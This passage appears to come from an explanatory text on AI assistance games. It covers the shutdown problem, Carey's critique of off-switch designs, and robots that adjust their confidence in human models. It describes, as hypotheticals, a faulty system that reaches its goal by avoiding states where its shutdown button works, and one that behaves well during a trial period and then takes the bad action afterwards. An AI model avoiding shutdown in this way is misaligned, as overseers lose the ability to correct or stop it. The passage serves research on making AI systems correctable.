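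This holds once q is above about 0.6%. A doubt this small is enough because people rarely order a shutdown without reason and the possible loss is large.

It is difficult to make a system uncertain about the right things. A reward function with 30 features, any of which might have the wrong sign, has over a billion possible combinations of signs. The system could also have the wrong discount factor or a false picture of what its actions do. Carey argues that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning on that scale is intractable. Any shortcuts engineers use instead may contain their own errors.

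This objection also applies to Milli and colleagues' trial period. Carey imagines a system that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial, the human always orders the good one and the system predicts every order correctly, but after the trial it performs the bad one every time.

The other reply is to require the system to shut down whenever someone tells it to. The human in Carey's example can then order the safe action first, and order a shutdown if the system tries to take the risky one. That yields 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty system can reach its goal without passing through a state where the shutdown button works, it will do so, and the average becomes negative again.

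Carey tries two ways to remove that incentive. A large reward for shutting down leads even a working system to switch itself off, which makes it useless. A shutdown reward equal to what the system would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the button leaves the system worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts. He would prefer a small module that is simple enough to verify and can override the rest of the system, which would have a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks an assistance game could accommodate such a design, but doesn't construct one.

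A rule to obey every order would also give up the gains from recognising slips, though a rule that covers only shutdown would give up much less. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to specified circumstances, which would let a designer narrow the rule further and exclude the case of the toddler in the car. The system would then have to recognise whether those circumstances apply, and it could get that wrong too.

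### Losing confidence while the interaction runs

An assistant can also check its human model against what the user does. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a small drone must cross a room without hitting someone walking there. In its human model, people head straight for a known destination and follow the Boltzmann formula. The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, instead of fixing one, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step the person takes.

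Fisac and colleagues interpret β as confidence in the model of the person, not as a measure of how rational the person is. For example, someone who walks around a puddle is acting sensibly, but if a drone can't detect the puddle, the detour will look irrational under its model.

A robot's confidence in its human model can fall quickly. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that β is 2 and otherwise thinks it is 0.1, and expects a left turn to be worth 2 points more to the person than a right turn. The probability of a right turn is 1.8% at the higher β and 45% at the lower one. After one right turn, the robot's belief in the higher β falls to 26%, and after a second to about 1%. The robot then predicts a wider range of movements and keeps further away. To let confidence recover, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) mixes a little of the starting belief back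 in at each step.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, comparing the adjustable β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the drone's model was complete, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the drone with the adjustable β stayed farther away and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination, it was several seconds faster and about as safe. The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, so these tests provide little evidence about tasks where a user and an assistant respond to each other.

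Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply the idea to learning what someone wants. Their robot arm infers θ and β together as a person guides it in moving a cup from a shelf to a table. Its three features are efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When 12 people demonstrated avoiding the laptop, 10 of the demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance it had no feature for, the robot had low confidence in every goal.

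The robot can infer from low confidence that it hasn't understood the correction, but not what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask, or disregard the correction and carry on. Disregarding the correction avoids learning something false, but it also means ignoring the person when the robot's model is wrong. In the off-switch example, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 made the assistant stop waiting for permission. If β drops because of a fault in the robot's model, treating the drop as evidence of an unreliable user leads to the wrong response. A designer who wants surprise to make an assistant more cautious has to build that in separately.

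A consistent bias may cause no surprise at all. Take the users choosing between short and long reports, with a reliability β and a bias b toward long ones. A user who wants a short report picks a long one with log-odds of b − β. If b is larger than β, an assistant that infers the goal and the reliability together from many picks will conclude that the user wants long reports, with an estimated reliability of

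$$\hat{\beta} = b - \beta$$

With a true β of 2 and a b of 5, the user picks the long option 95% of the time and the assistant estimates β as 3. It is wrong about the goal and overestimates the user's reliability. It would lose confidence only if b were close to β, because the bias and the preference would then nearly cancel and the picks would look random.

Something similar happened with the robot arm. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they were protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots consider more possible goals, because some goal will fit almost any single input. This is another drawback of a broad prior, which helps an assistant accept a correction but can also lead it to attribute the correction to the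 wrong goal.

More varied evidence can expose the mistake. In the robot's case, the other demonstrations passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed fairly low when it considered all 12 together. Asking the user to pick again between a short and a long report would only repeat the bias, but watching whether the user later shortens the long report might reveal it. An assistant could also compare picks across users. If it knows from an independent source that 60% of people want short reports, it should expect 42% of picks to be for long ones. With a b of 5, the actual share would be 97%, which no amount of random error could explain.
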